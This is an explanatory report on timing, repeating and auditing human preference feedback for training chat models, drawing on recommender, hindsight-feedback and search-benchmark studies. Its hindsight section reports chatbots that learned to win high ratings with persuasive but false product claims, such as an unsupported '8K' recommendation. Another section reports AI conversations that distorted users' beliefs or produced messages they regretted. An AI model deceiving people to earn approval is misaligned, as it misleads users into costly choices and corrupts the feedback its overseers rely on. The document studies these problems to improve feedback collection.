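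People can also judge something before they have experienced enough of it. *Interface Design to Mitigate Inflation in Recommender Systems* (2023) examined a music-discovery app that started making users wait before they could press "dislike", "like" or "super-like". After that, users became pickier and their rating habits more alike. A randomised trial then varied the length of the wait. A similar timer might help annotators who can click on the winner before they finish reading both answers.

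### Waiting for the consequences

Advice is harder to judge immediately than a song, because its value depends on what happens when someone follows it. A rater who judges advice right away has to predict the outcome, and the advice itself influences that prediction.

Suppose a good purchase is worth 1 and a bad one is worth −1. A chatbot convinces a customer that a television is 95% likely to suit them, so they expect a value of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 and give a high rating. If the true chance is 20%, the expected value is 0.20 − 0.80 = −0.60. Training on immediate ratings rewards the chatbot for raising the customer's estimate, whether or not the higher estimate is accurate.

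In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a remedy in which the evaluator sees a simulated outcome before giving feedback. In their main setting, a customer needs a product with a particular feature. The shop has three options, and its chatbot knows details about them that the customer can't see. The true utility of the chatbot's advice is 0 if the customer buys nothing, −1 if the purchase lacks the feature, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

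The training feedback came from Llama 3.1 70B, an AI model playing a customer. It talked to two chatbots, decided what to buy from each and picked the service it preferred. In one version, it gave this preference straight after the conversations. In the other, called partial hindsight, it was first told whether its purchases had the required feature. The researchers collected 11,000 preferences for each task and trained small chat models on them. The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B, with satisfaction and utility each measured from −1 to 1.

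| Training method | Feedback given | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | At once | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Reinforcement learning | After the outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Direct preference optimization | At once | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Direct preference optimization | After the outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

A utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something without the feature they needed, yet their satisfaction was near the maximum. In one conversation, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback recommended a $1,010 television as the cheapest with 8K resolution, although the shop's data didn't specify that television's resolution.

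Liang and colleagues then had 200 people play the customer, with 100 assigned to each kind of chatbot (this time based on Llama 3 8B). Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| Chatbot trained on | First rating | Second rating | True utility | Regret rate |
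|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Feedback after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings differed by 0.05, within the margin of error of about 0.28. Their second ratings differed by more than a point.

The fall from 3.74 to 2.65 happened because people had learned a fact, not because they were inconsistent or their tastes had drifted. Elapsed time played no part, since the whole study took a typical participant about five minutes. A repeat study that ignored what annotators learned between their two answers would count such changes as contradictions.

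The second rating was bound to track true utility fairly well, because the researchers assigned each person a requirement and then told them whether the product met it. Real outcomes are less clear-cut, and these customers weren't spending their own money. The more informative result is that the first rating was a poor guide to true utility.

The evidence that an AI model can substitute for human evaluators is also weak. In a separate check, the AI's preference matched the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios. But ten out of ten is compatible with a true agreement rate as low as about 70%, and the majority vote doesn't show how many individuals disagreed.

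People judging in hindsight can miss a better option because they see only the consequences of what they chose. Liang and colleagues report a failure case in which a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight said a $950 model was the only suitable one, although a $770 model also had the racks. The customer would find that the $950 machine had the racks they wanted and might never learn that they had overpaid by $180.

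How long to wait depends on how quickly the consequences arrive. Liang and colleagues prove that if each period's benefits count γ times as much as those of the period before, a judgement made after N periods misses at most a fraction γ^(N+1) of the largest possible difference between two pieces of advice. With γ = 0.9 and periods of a month, an immediate judgement misses at most 90% of that difference, a judgement after a year 25%, and one after two years 7%. They assume that people correctly value what they have already seen, apart from random error, and they don't account for forgetting, which gets worse over the same two years.

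### Real advice and real regret

Advice doesn't always look worse once people have experienced its consequences. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025) describes a randomised trial of 2,302 people in Britain, some of whom discussed their health, careers or relationships with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Three quarters of those who received advice reported following it. Their well-being fell at first, but two to three weeks later it was no different from that of a control group who had chatted casually. An early measurement alone would have suggested that the advice did harm. Without the control group, the researchers couldn't have told whether the advice had anything to do with the later recovery.

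*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. In separate data from users who had left feedback, conversations with moderate or severe potential for such distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average. But in a cluster of about 50 cases, people sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and often regretted it immediately, with typical comments including "It wasn't me".

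These cases are rare, but they suggest that people can regret an action within minutes of taking it. They come from different conversations than the thumbs-up data, so they don't show that the same people approved first and regretted it later. In another cluster of about 50 cases, users came to believe elaborate conspiracy theories and acted on them, and most kept believing them. These users might give the same approval if asked again a month later, because waiting helps only if people find out what went wrong.

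### A television judged three times

Suppose a chatbot recommends a television, saying it is 8K, and the buyer rates the advice 5 out of 5. When the television arrives, it turns out not to be 8K, and the buyer lowers the rating to 1. A year later, the buyer likes the television and has found almost nothing to watch in 8K, so they raise the rating to 4.

| When the buyer judges | What the judgement measures | What can distort it |
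|---|---|---|
| At once | Whether the advice was clear, polite and convincing | False claims the buyer can't check |
| After two weeks' use | Whether the product matches the description | A faulty unit, or disappointment about one feature |
| After a year | Whether the purchase improved the buyer's life | Forgetting, habit, luck and newer products |

The three ratings measure different things, so they don't really conflict. A developer who wants a polite chatbot can use the first, and one who wants an accurate chatbot needs the second. The third is closest to what the buyer ultimately cares about, but training on it alone would reward a false statement that happened to do no harm. A developer could avoid this by checking the chatbot's claims against the product data, which requires no preference judgement.

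Luck adds a lot of noise to late judgements. Suppose 5% of one model of television break within a year and 10% of another. If we compare one random buyer of each, 86% of the time both televisions work or both are broken, so the outcome doesn't show which buyer got better advice. In the other 14% of pairs, the buyer of the less reliable model has the working television about a third of the time. Feedback based on outcomes therefore needs many more labels than well-informed judgements would, unless evaluators also see the failure rates.

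### Which judgement should count

Sometimes a person answers the same question twice, with the same information, and gives different judgements. The developer could then train on the first judgement, the latest, an average of the two, or a new one made after reflection.

The first judgement has the advantage of not being influenced by an earlier choice. After choosing between two options, people tend to value the chosen one more and the rejected one less, and PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make* (2012) reports that this effect can last three years. A later judgement may therefore partly reflect the first. For some purposes, the first reaction is also what matters. A joke that made someone laugh has worked, even if they find it feeble a week later.

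Using the latest judgement makes sense when people have learned something or changed their priorities, because a chatbot serves them as they are now. Keswani and colleagues argue that ignoring legitimate changes in someone's moral views would reduce their trust in the system. But a later judgement isn't necessarily better, since someone may give it at the end of a tiring session.

Averaging works best when the difference is mostly noise. Suppose each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of σ, and the person's real view has moved by Δ between the two. As estimates of the current view, their expected squared errors are:

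latest rating: σ²

average of both: σ²/2 + Δ²/4

The average is more accurate than the latest rating as long as Δ is less than 1.41σ. With a standard error of 10 points out of 100, as in the earlier examples, the latest rating is more accurate only if the real view has moved by more than 14 points. Random error alone typically produces a gap of about that size between two ratings, so the developer can't infer Δ from a single pair.

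A judgement made after reflection appeals to people who think a system should follow the views someone would endorse on careful thought. An annotator's earlier answers only need to stay hidden until the developer has measured repeat agreement. The developer could then show the annotator their two conflicting answers and ask which one they stand by, though it would be wise not to reveal which came first. Collecting judgements this way is expensive, and reflection may favour considerations that are easy to put into words. An annotator who found an answer patronising may struggle to explain why and talk themselves out of that reaction.

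The right option depends mainly on why the judgement changed. Keswani and colleagues draw the same conclusion about participants in their kidney study whose answers kept varying. If these people were still forming their priorities, a developer should keep asking and follow the views they eventually reach. If they had deliberately weighed many factors each time, the developer could follow their current views and point out the contradictions to them.

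### Why choices alone rarely settle it

Suppose an annotator picks A in January and B in June. As in the earlier example, they express their current preference 85% of the time, and 10% of preferences reverse between the two months. If A and B were equally likely to be the favourite at the start, only about 25% of such contradictions come from a real reversal. In the rest, the annotator's preference stayed the same, but they picked the other option in one of the two months.

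If the annotator is asked again in June and picks B a second time, the probability of a real reversal rises to 35%, but no number of further Bs can raise it above 39%. Repeated Bs can establish that the annotator prefers B now, but the only evidence that they ever preferred A is one answer from January, which may have been a slip. If they had picked A twice in January, the limit would be 78%. A developer who wants to recognise changes of mind later therefore has to repeat some questions at the start, because later repeats can't make up for missing early ones.

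Recording annotators' confidence could provide some of the same benefit. If annotators slip on only 3% of the choices they mark as certain, one certain A in January is about as informative as two ordinary ones and also gives a limit of 78%. Existing scales may be less informative than that, since the repeat agreement for "much better" choices in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* implies a slip rate of about 15% if nobody changed their mind. The wording of comments might also help, since according to Behavioral Scientist's *Too Much of a Good Thing*, opinions last longer when people express them with more feeling, for example by calling something "amazing" rather than "excellent".

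An annotator's reasons for changing a judgement can distinguish cases that look the same from confidence alone. Here are some reasons an annotator might give for switching from A to B, with a sensible response to each.

| Reason for the change | Which judgement to use |
|---|---|
| "I missed a mistake in A the first time" | The later one |
| "I care less about detail than I used to" | The later one for today's model, with the earlier one kept under its date |
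| "I was rushing this time" | The earlier one |
| "They're about equally good" | Both, as a tie |

This needn't cost much. Liang and colleagues asked every participant for a two-sentence explanation within their five-minute study.

But people can give fluent reasons for choices they never made, as *Aligning to Illusions* reports. A stated reason is therefore a hypothesis that the developer can test on other comparisons. If an annotator really has come to care less about detail, they should also pick the shorter answer more often in new pairs where the longer one's main advantage is its detail. If their other choices haven't changed, they probably made up the explanation on the spot, and it's better to treat the two conflicting labels as a close call.

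## How often to repeat and refresh feedback collection

A developer might go back to annotators to find out how stable their judgements are, to make a particular label more reliable, or to replace a label that no longer matches what people want. The purpose determines which items to repeat, whom to ask and what to do with the old answer.

| Purpose | Items to ask about | People to ask | What to do with the old label |
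|---|---|---|---|
| Measure stability | A random sample | The annotators who gave the labels | Keep it unchanged for comparison |
| Improve a label | Those where a mistake would do the most harm | The same annotator for a personal preference, several people for a general one | Combine it with the new answers |
| Replace an outdated label | Those affected by a known change | Current annotators | Store it with its date |

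It is hard to serve all these purposes with one round of questions. A developer who asks again only about labels that look wrong will make the dataset seem less stable than it is. If new answers overwrite the old ones, nobody can later work out how many changed.

### Repeats or new items

Suppose an annotator departs from their usual preference 15% of the time, the rate that 74% repeat agreement implies if nobody changes their mind. A developer with money for three labels could get one label for each of three pairs of answers, or three labels for a single pair. If the errors are independent, the majority of three is wrong this often:

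3 × 0.15² × 0.85 + 0.15³ = 6.1%

Labelling one pair three times gives a much more reliable label, but the developer ends up with one labelled pair instead of three. A rough measure of the information in a label with error rate e is (1 − 2e)², which is 1 for a label that is never wrong and 0 for one chosen at random. By this measure, three new pairs labelled once each give 3 × 0.49 = 1.47, while one pair labelled three times gives 0.77. A single pair can never give more than 1, however many times it is labelled.

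| Error rate of one answer | Three new pairs | One pair, majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.43 | 0.97 |
| 15% | 1.47 | 0.77 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| 35% | 0.27 | 0.19 |

New pairs win at every error rate, although their advantage shrinks as the answers get noisier.

If one person gives all three answers, the errors probably won't be independent, so repeats help less. Suppose the annotator consistently misreads 5% of pairs and makes random mistakes on about 10.5% of the others. A single answer is still wrong 15% of the time, but the majority of three is wrong 7.9% of the time, and more repeats can never reduce that below 5%. Asking other annotators avoids relying on one person's misreading, but it also adds differences in taste.

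Repeats can still be the better choice when new items are expensive or scarce. For example, annotators may have to hold a long conversation with a chatbot before there is anything to compare. By the measure above, three labels per pair give more information for the money once producing a pair costs about 2.5 times as much as judging it. If a dataset contains only 40 conversations about a rare drug reaction, the developer may have no new ones to label.

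Fixed test sets are another exception. To compare this year's reward model with last year's, a developer has to test both on the same pairs, and any wrong labels distort every comparison. If 15% of the labels are wrong, a reward model that always picks the annotators' usual preference scores only 85%. Using the majority of three labels for each pair raises that score to 94%.

Repeats also make sense where a wrong label could do serious harm, for example in deciding which medical answers are safe. Across 1,000 pairs, taking the majority of three judgements would reduce the expected number of wrong labels from 150 to 61. The developer can get the same result by asking twice and adding a third judgement only where the first two disagree, which happens for about 26% of pairs. This takes an average of 2.26 judgements per pair instead of 3. Compared with asking once, it takes about 14 extra judgements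 for each mistake avoided.

### Asking the same person again

Recommender systems, which suggest films or products, depend on ratings that users often can't reproduce. *Rate it again* (2009) proposes reducing this noise before training by having users rate items a second time. The same team's patent application, *Denoising explicit feedback for recommender systems* (Amatriain, Pujol and colleagues, 2011), describes the procedure. If a user's two ratings of an item match, the system keeps that rating. If they differ by more than a set threshold, it deletes the item's rating from that user's data. Otherwise, it keeps whichever rating is closer to the middle of the scale. With a threshold of one star, the system would replace ratings of 5 and 4 with a 4, and delete ratings of 5 and 2.

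Amatriain and colleagues choose the milder rating because it has less influence on recommendations and so does less damage if it is wrong. They report significant improvements in the accuracy of standard algorithms, though they don't give the size of these improvements in the application. But the rule pulls ratings towards the middle, which makes it harder to tell a user's favourites from films they merely liked.

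Amatriain and colleagues consider it unrealistic to have people re-rate everything, so they looked for the ratings most worth checking. Re-asking about extreme ratings improved predictions more than re-asking about mild ones, even though mild ratings are typically less consistent. They suggest this is because extreme ratings have more influence on recommendations and because the usual error measure penalises large mistakes heavily. They also propose having every user re-rate a few items, then sending most of the remaining re-rating requests to the least consistent users.

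For preference labels, the closest equivalent would be to check "much better" judgements first, or labels that differ strongly from the reward model's predictions. Checking only labels that differ from the predictions could make the reward model look more accurate than it is. Some of these labels will change by chance, always towards the model's prediction, while equally unreliable labels that agree with the model will go unchecked.

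Experiments with numerical guesses offer some evidence on how long to wait before asking again. In 2008 the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people eight factual questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess, either at once or three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess, and averaging helped more when the guesses were three weeks apart. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Measuring the crowd within again* (2014), with a plan they had registered in advance. The table shows the mean squared error in both studies.

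| Study | Second guess | People | First guess | Average of both | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vul and Pashler | At once | 255 | 555 | 508 | 47 |
| Vul and Pashler | After three weeks | 173 | 542 | 447 | 95 |
| Steegen and colleagues | At once | 471 | 589 | 541 | 48 |
| Steegen and colleagues | After three weeks | 140 | 517 | 467 | 50 |

Averaging helped in all four groups, but waiting added almost nothing in the replication. When the two studies are weighted by their precision, the estimated extra benefit of waiting is about 16, with a margin of error of about 20, so it could be zero.

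The wait does seem to have made the second guess more independent of the first. The published averages imply that the errors in the two guesses had a correlation of about 0.80 in the replication when the second followed at once, and 0.69 after three weeks, compared with 0.71 and 0.55 in the original study. But in the replication, second guesses were 14% less accurate than first guesses after three weeks, compared with 4% when people guessed again at once, and this lower accuracy cancelled out the benefit of greater independence.

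These results carry over to preferences only in part. Researchers could check that averaging moved people closer to the true answer to the airport question, but a preference has no true answer to check against, and it may itself change during the wait. Averaging a choice of A with a later choice of B can only produce a tie, and asking for a different answer the second time makes no sense when there are only two options. A second answer probably still adds more after a break, because two answers given minutes apart are likely to share the same misreading or mood. Nobody has measured how long that break should be for preference labels.

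### How large an audit has to be

To compare repeat agreement at two intervals, a developer needs approximately this many repeats at each:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two agreement rates. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The table starts from 80% agreement at the shorter interval.

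| Agreement at the longer interval | Repeats at each interval |
|---|---|
| 78% | 6,500 |
| 76% | 1,680 |
| 74% | 770 |
| 70% | 290 |

A few hundred repeats are therefore enough to catch a large fall, but detecting a loss of two points takes thousands.

These figures treat every repeat as independent, although some annotators are more consistent than others. If different people supply the repeats at each interval, the required number must be multiplied by the clustering factor from earlier, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of repeats per annotator and ρ is the correlation between repeats from the same annotator. The spread between annotators in the two experiments by Abercrombie and colleagues implies a ρ of about 0.005 for the four labelling tasks and 0.12 for hate speech. With 12 repeats per annotator, the 770 rises to 810 at the lower correlation and 1,790 at the higher. With 50 per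 annotator, it rises to 960 and 5,300. Twelve repeats from each of 80 people therefore give a more precise estimate than 50 from each of 20.

Using the same annotators at both intervals removes much of this penalty, because an inconsistent annotator lowers both rates. Some of the penalty remains if annotators' views change at different speeds.

### A three-month schedule

Suppose a developer has 80 annotators and expects a fifth of them to leave within three months. The annotators could make these extra judgements alongside their ordinary work.

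| Day | Pairs each annotator judges again | Anchor pairs each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 from earlier in the session | 5 | 1,360 |
| 14 | 12 from day 0 and 12 from earlier in the session | 5 | 2,320 |
| 90 | 12 others from day 0 and 12 from earlier in the session | 5 | 2,320 |

On day 0, the developer picks 36 of each annotator's pairs at random and assigns 12 to each interval, so that the pairs at each interval are equally hard on average. If 64 annotators finish, they provide 768 repeats at each interval, about the number needed to detect a fall from 80% to 74%.

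Repeating pairs within the same session on later days shows whether annotators have become less careful. If they also agree with themselves less within a session by day 90, at least part of their disagreement with their day 0 judgements is probably inconsistency rather than a change of view. The pairs for this check should come from a reserve made at the same time as the day 0 pairs, because newer outputs may be harder to tell apart.

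The anchor pairs come from a fixed set of 20, and each annotator sees a different five each time, so nobody can recognise an anchor from an earlier visit. With about 400 anchor judgements per visit, the developer could detect a change of roughly seven percentage points or more in, for example, how often the panel chooses the longer answer.

Every judgement needs a timestamp and a code that identifies the annotator across sessions. The order of the answers, the version of the instructions and the models that wrote the answers are also useful to record. Zhang and colleagues tested whether an idea's position in the survey, the quality of the ideas before it or the time of day predicted the score that scientists gave their repeated idea, and found no significant effects. With 63 participants, the study could have missed a moderate effect, and these details take almost no effort to log.

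Some parts of the schedule have better support than others.

| Part of the schedule | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Same-session repeats | Statistics: without them, inconsistency and real change look alike |
| Two later dates | Statistics: a single later date can't show whether agreement levels off |
| Day 14 | Precedent in annotation studies, though people may still remember some answers |
| Day 90 | Judgement: there is very little evidence beyond two months |
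| 12 repeats per interval | A calculation that assumes a fall from 80% to 74% |
| 20 anchor pairs | Judgement |
| A fifth of annotators leaving | A guess: Abercrombie and colleagues lost nearly half in two weeks |

The developer should use these results to decide when to check again. If agreement on day 90 is about the same as within a session, the developer can reasonably wait a year. If it has fallen since day 14, another check at six months would show whether it is still falling.

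High repeat agreement doesn't prove that annotators are judging what the developer intends. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". That person may repeat their answers almost perfectly, while another annotator just as reliably rewards emotional support. To find such differences, a developer would need to use several items for each criterion or ask annotators how they interpret it.

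### When to collect new labels

A developer may need new comparisons within weeks because the chat model's outputs change. Meta found this when the reward model for its character chatbots lost about 15 points of accuracy in under a month. Collecting in successive batches keeps the labels relevant to the model's current outputs and gives the team time to fix its instructions. Lambert's *Preference Data* describes a typical contract with a data supplier as six weeks of weekly deliveries. The first weeks are mainly for calibration, and teams expect to discard a larger share of that data. They hope to see the labels improve the model by the fourth or fifth week. Suppliers plan their workforce weeks or months ahead, so a developer who orders only after seeing clear signs of trouble may have to keep using old labels until new ones arrive.

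A small weekly check can give earlier warning that the reward model's accuracy is dropping. If annotators compare 200 pairs of the current model's answers, the developer can measure that accuracy to within about seven percentage points, which is enough to notice a drop like Meta's.

| Finding | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model does worse on new pairs, but annotators still agree with their old labels | The outputs have changed | Collect comparisons of current outputs and keep the old labels |
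| The panel's choices on anchor pairs shift | The panel's standard has moved, or the panel has different members | Have current annotators judge a sample of old pairs again |
| Agreement falls with the interval, but not within a session | People's views have changed | Find the affected topics and collect new labels there |
| Agreement falls within a session | Annotators are tired, careless or confused | Fix the task before buying more labels |

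A change of supplier, instructions or interface is also a good reason to run these checks. No good evidence supports a fixed expiry period, such as six months, for preference labels in general.

Even when some preferences have changed, labelling new pairs may be a better use of money than relabelling old ones. Suppose 10% of preferences have reversed in no particular direction, and annotators still get 15% of labels wrong. An old label's squared signal is then 0.31, compared with 0.49 for a fresh one. Relabelling the old pair and using both answers raises its squared signal to about 0.59, a gain of 0.28. Labelling a new pair instead adds 0.49, and the old label still contributes its 0.31.

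Replacing old labels is more useful when views have moved in a shared direction, because the old labels will all bias the reward model in the same direction. The developer could have annotators judge a few hundred old pairs again to learn what has changed, then correct, give less weight to, or remove the other labels that the change affects.

### A search benchmark judged again

Test sets also age, which has been well studied in search engines. Researchers compare search systems on test collections, which are fixed sets of queries and documents with human judgements of how relevant each document is. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) had new annotators re-judge a popular 2019 collection, with 43 queries from Bing's search logs. Eight search researchers, two per query, each graded about 1,125 passages on a scale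 from "non-relevant" to "perfectly relevant".

The new grades matched the old ones poorly, with a kappa between 0.11 and 0.19 depending on the group. Yet the ranking of search systems hardly changed. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between rankings based on the old and new grades was 0.88, which means about 94% of pairs of systems kept their order. Much of the disagreement about individual passages seems to have cancelled out across queries.

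Systems that used large language models, or had learned to imitate them, moved the most in the ranking. For example, systems that used GPT-4o to reorder the results of a simple keyword search fell significantly. Parry and colleagues suspect that years of development against the same judgements have fitted some systems to one group's idea of relevance. That can't be the whole explanation, since RankZephyr, which had learned from a large language model, often rose. They think the GPT-4o systems most likely fell because GPT-4o is sensitive to the order of the passages it was given.

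Parry and colleagues also ranked the passages by the new annotators' average grades and scored this human ranking against the 2019 judgements, as they would a search system's. It scored 0.81 out of 1 on the collection's standard measure, and the best systems already scored 0.78 to 0.80. The researchers therefore treat 0.81 as a practical upper limit, since a higher score may only show a closer fit to the original annotators' opinions. The limit is approximate because the human score has a margin of error of about 0.05.

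The same reasoning applies to a preference test set. If 15% of its labels are random errors, a reward model that scores 84% can gain only about one more point without fitting those errors. The developer should then improve the labels or build a new test set, even if the old one is only a few months old.

Different people made the old and new judgements in the search study, so it doesn't show that anyone's judgement changed. Many queries also left room for interpretation. For a query about types of speech disorder caused by cerebral palsy, one annotator imagined the user as the sibling of someone with the condition, while the other imagined a reader who already knew the medical terms. The second annotator rejected nearly every passage. Developers who expect to re-judge a test set should store a short description of what each user wanted, so that new annotators don't have to guess.

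### The cost of asking twice

Parry and colleagues call re-annotation "incredibly costly", even though they limited the work. Their annotators judged every passage that had originally received a grade above "non-relevant", but only a sample of the rest. Of 800 passages in that sample, 13% received a different grade, usually just one step higher.

For training, the figures earlier in this section mostly favour spending money on new pairs over repeats. But new pairs can't show whether the old labels still hold, and repeating a small subset is enough to monitor them. The size of an audit depends on the change it has to detect, not on the size of the dataset, so the 6,000 judgements in the three-month schedule would add 6% to a collection of 100,000 labels but only 0.6% to a collection of a million. Lambert puts a smaller data contract at about $500,000, and 6% of that is $30,000. A developer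 willing to miss anything smaller than a fall from 80% to 70% could use about 290 repeats at each interval.

An audit of this size can show that agreement has fallen overall, but it can't reliably show which topics are responsible. Checking ten topics separately with the same precision would take ten times as many repeats. A developer who can check only one or two topics could start with questions about values, where Ghafouri and colleagues expect unstable answers to be most common.
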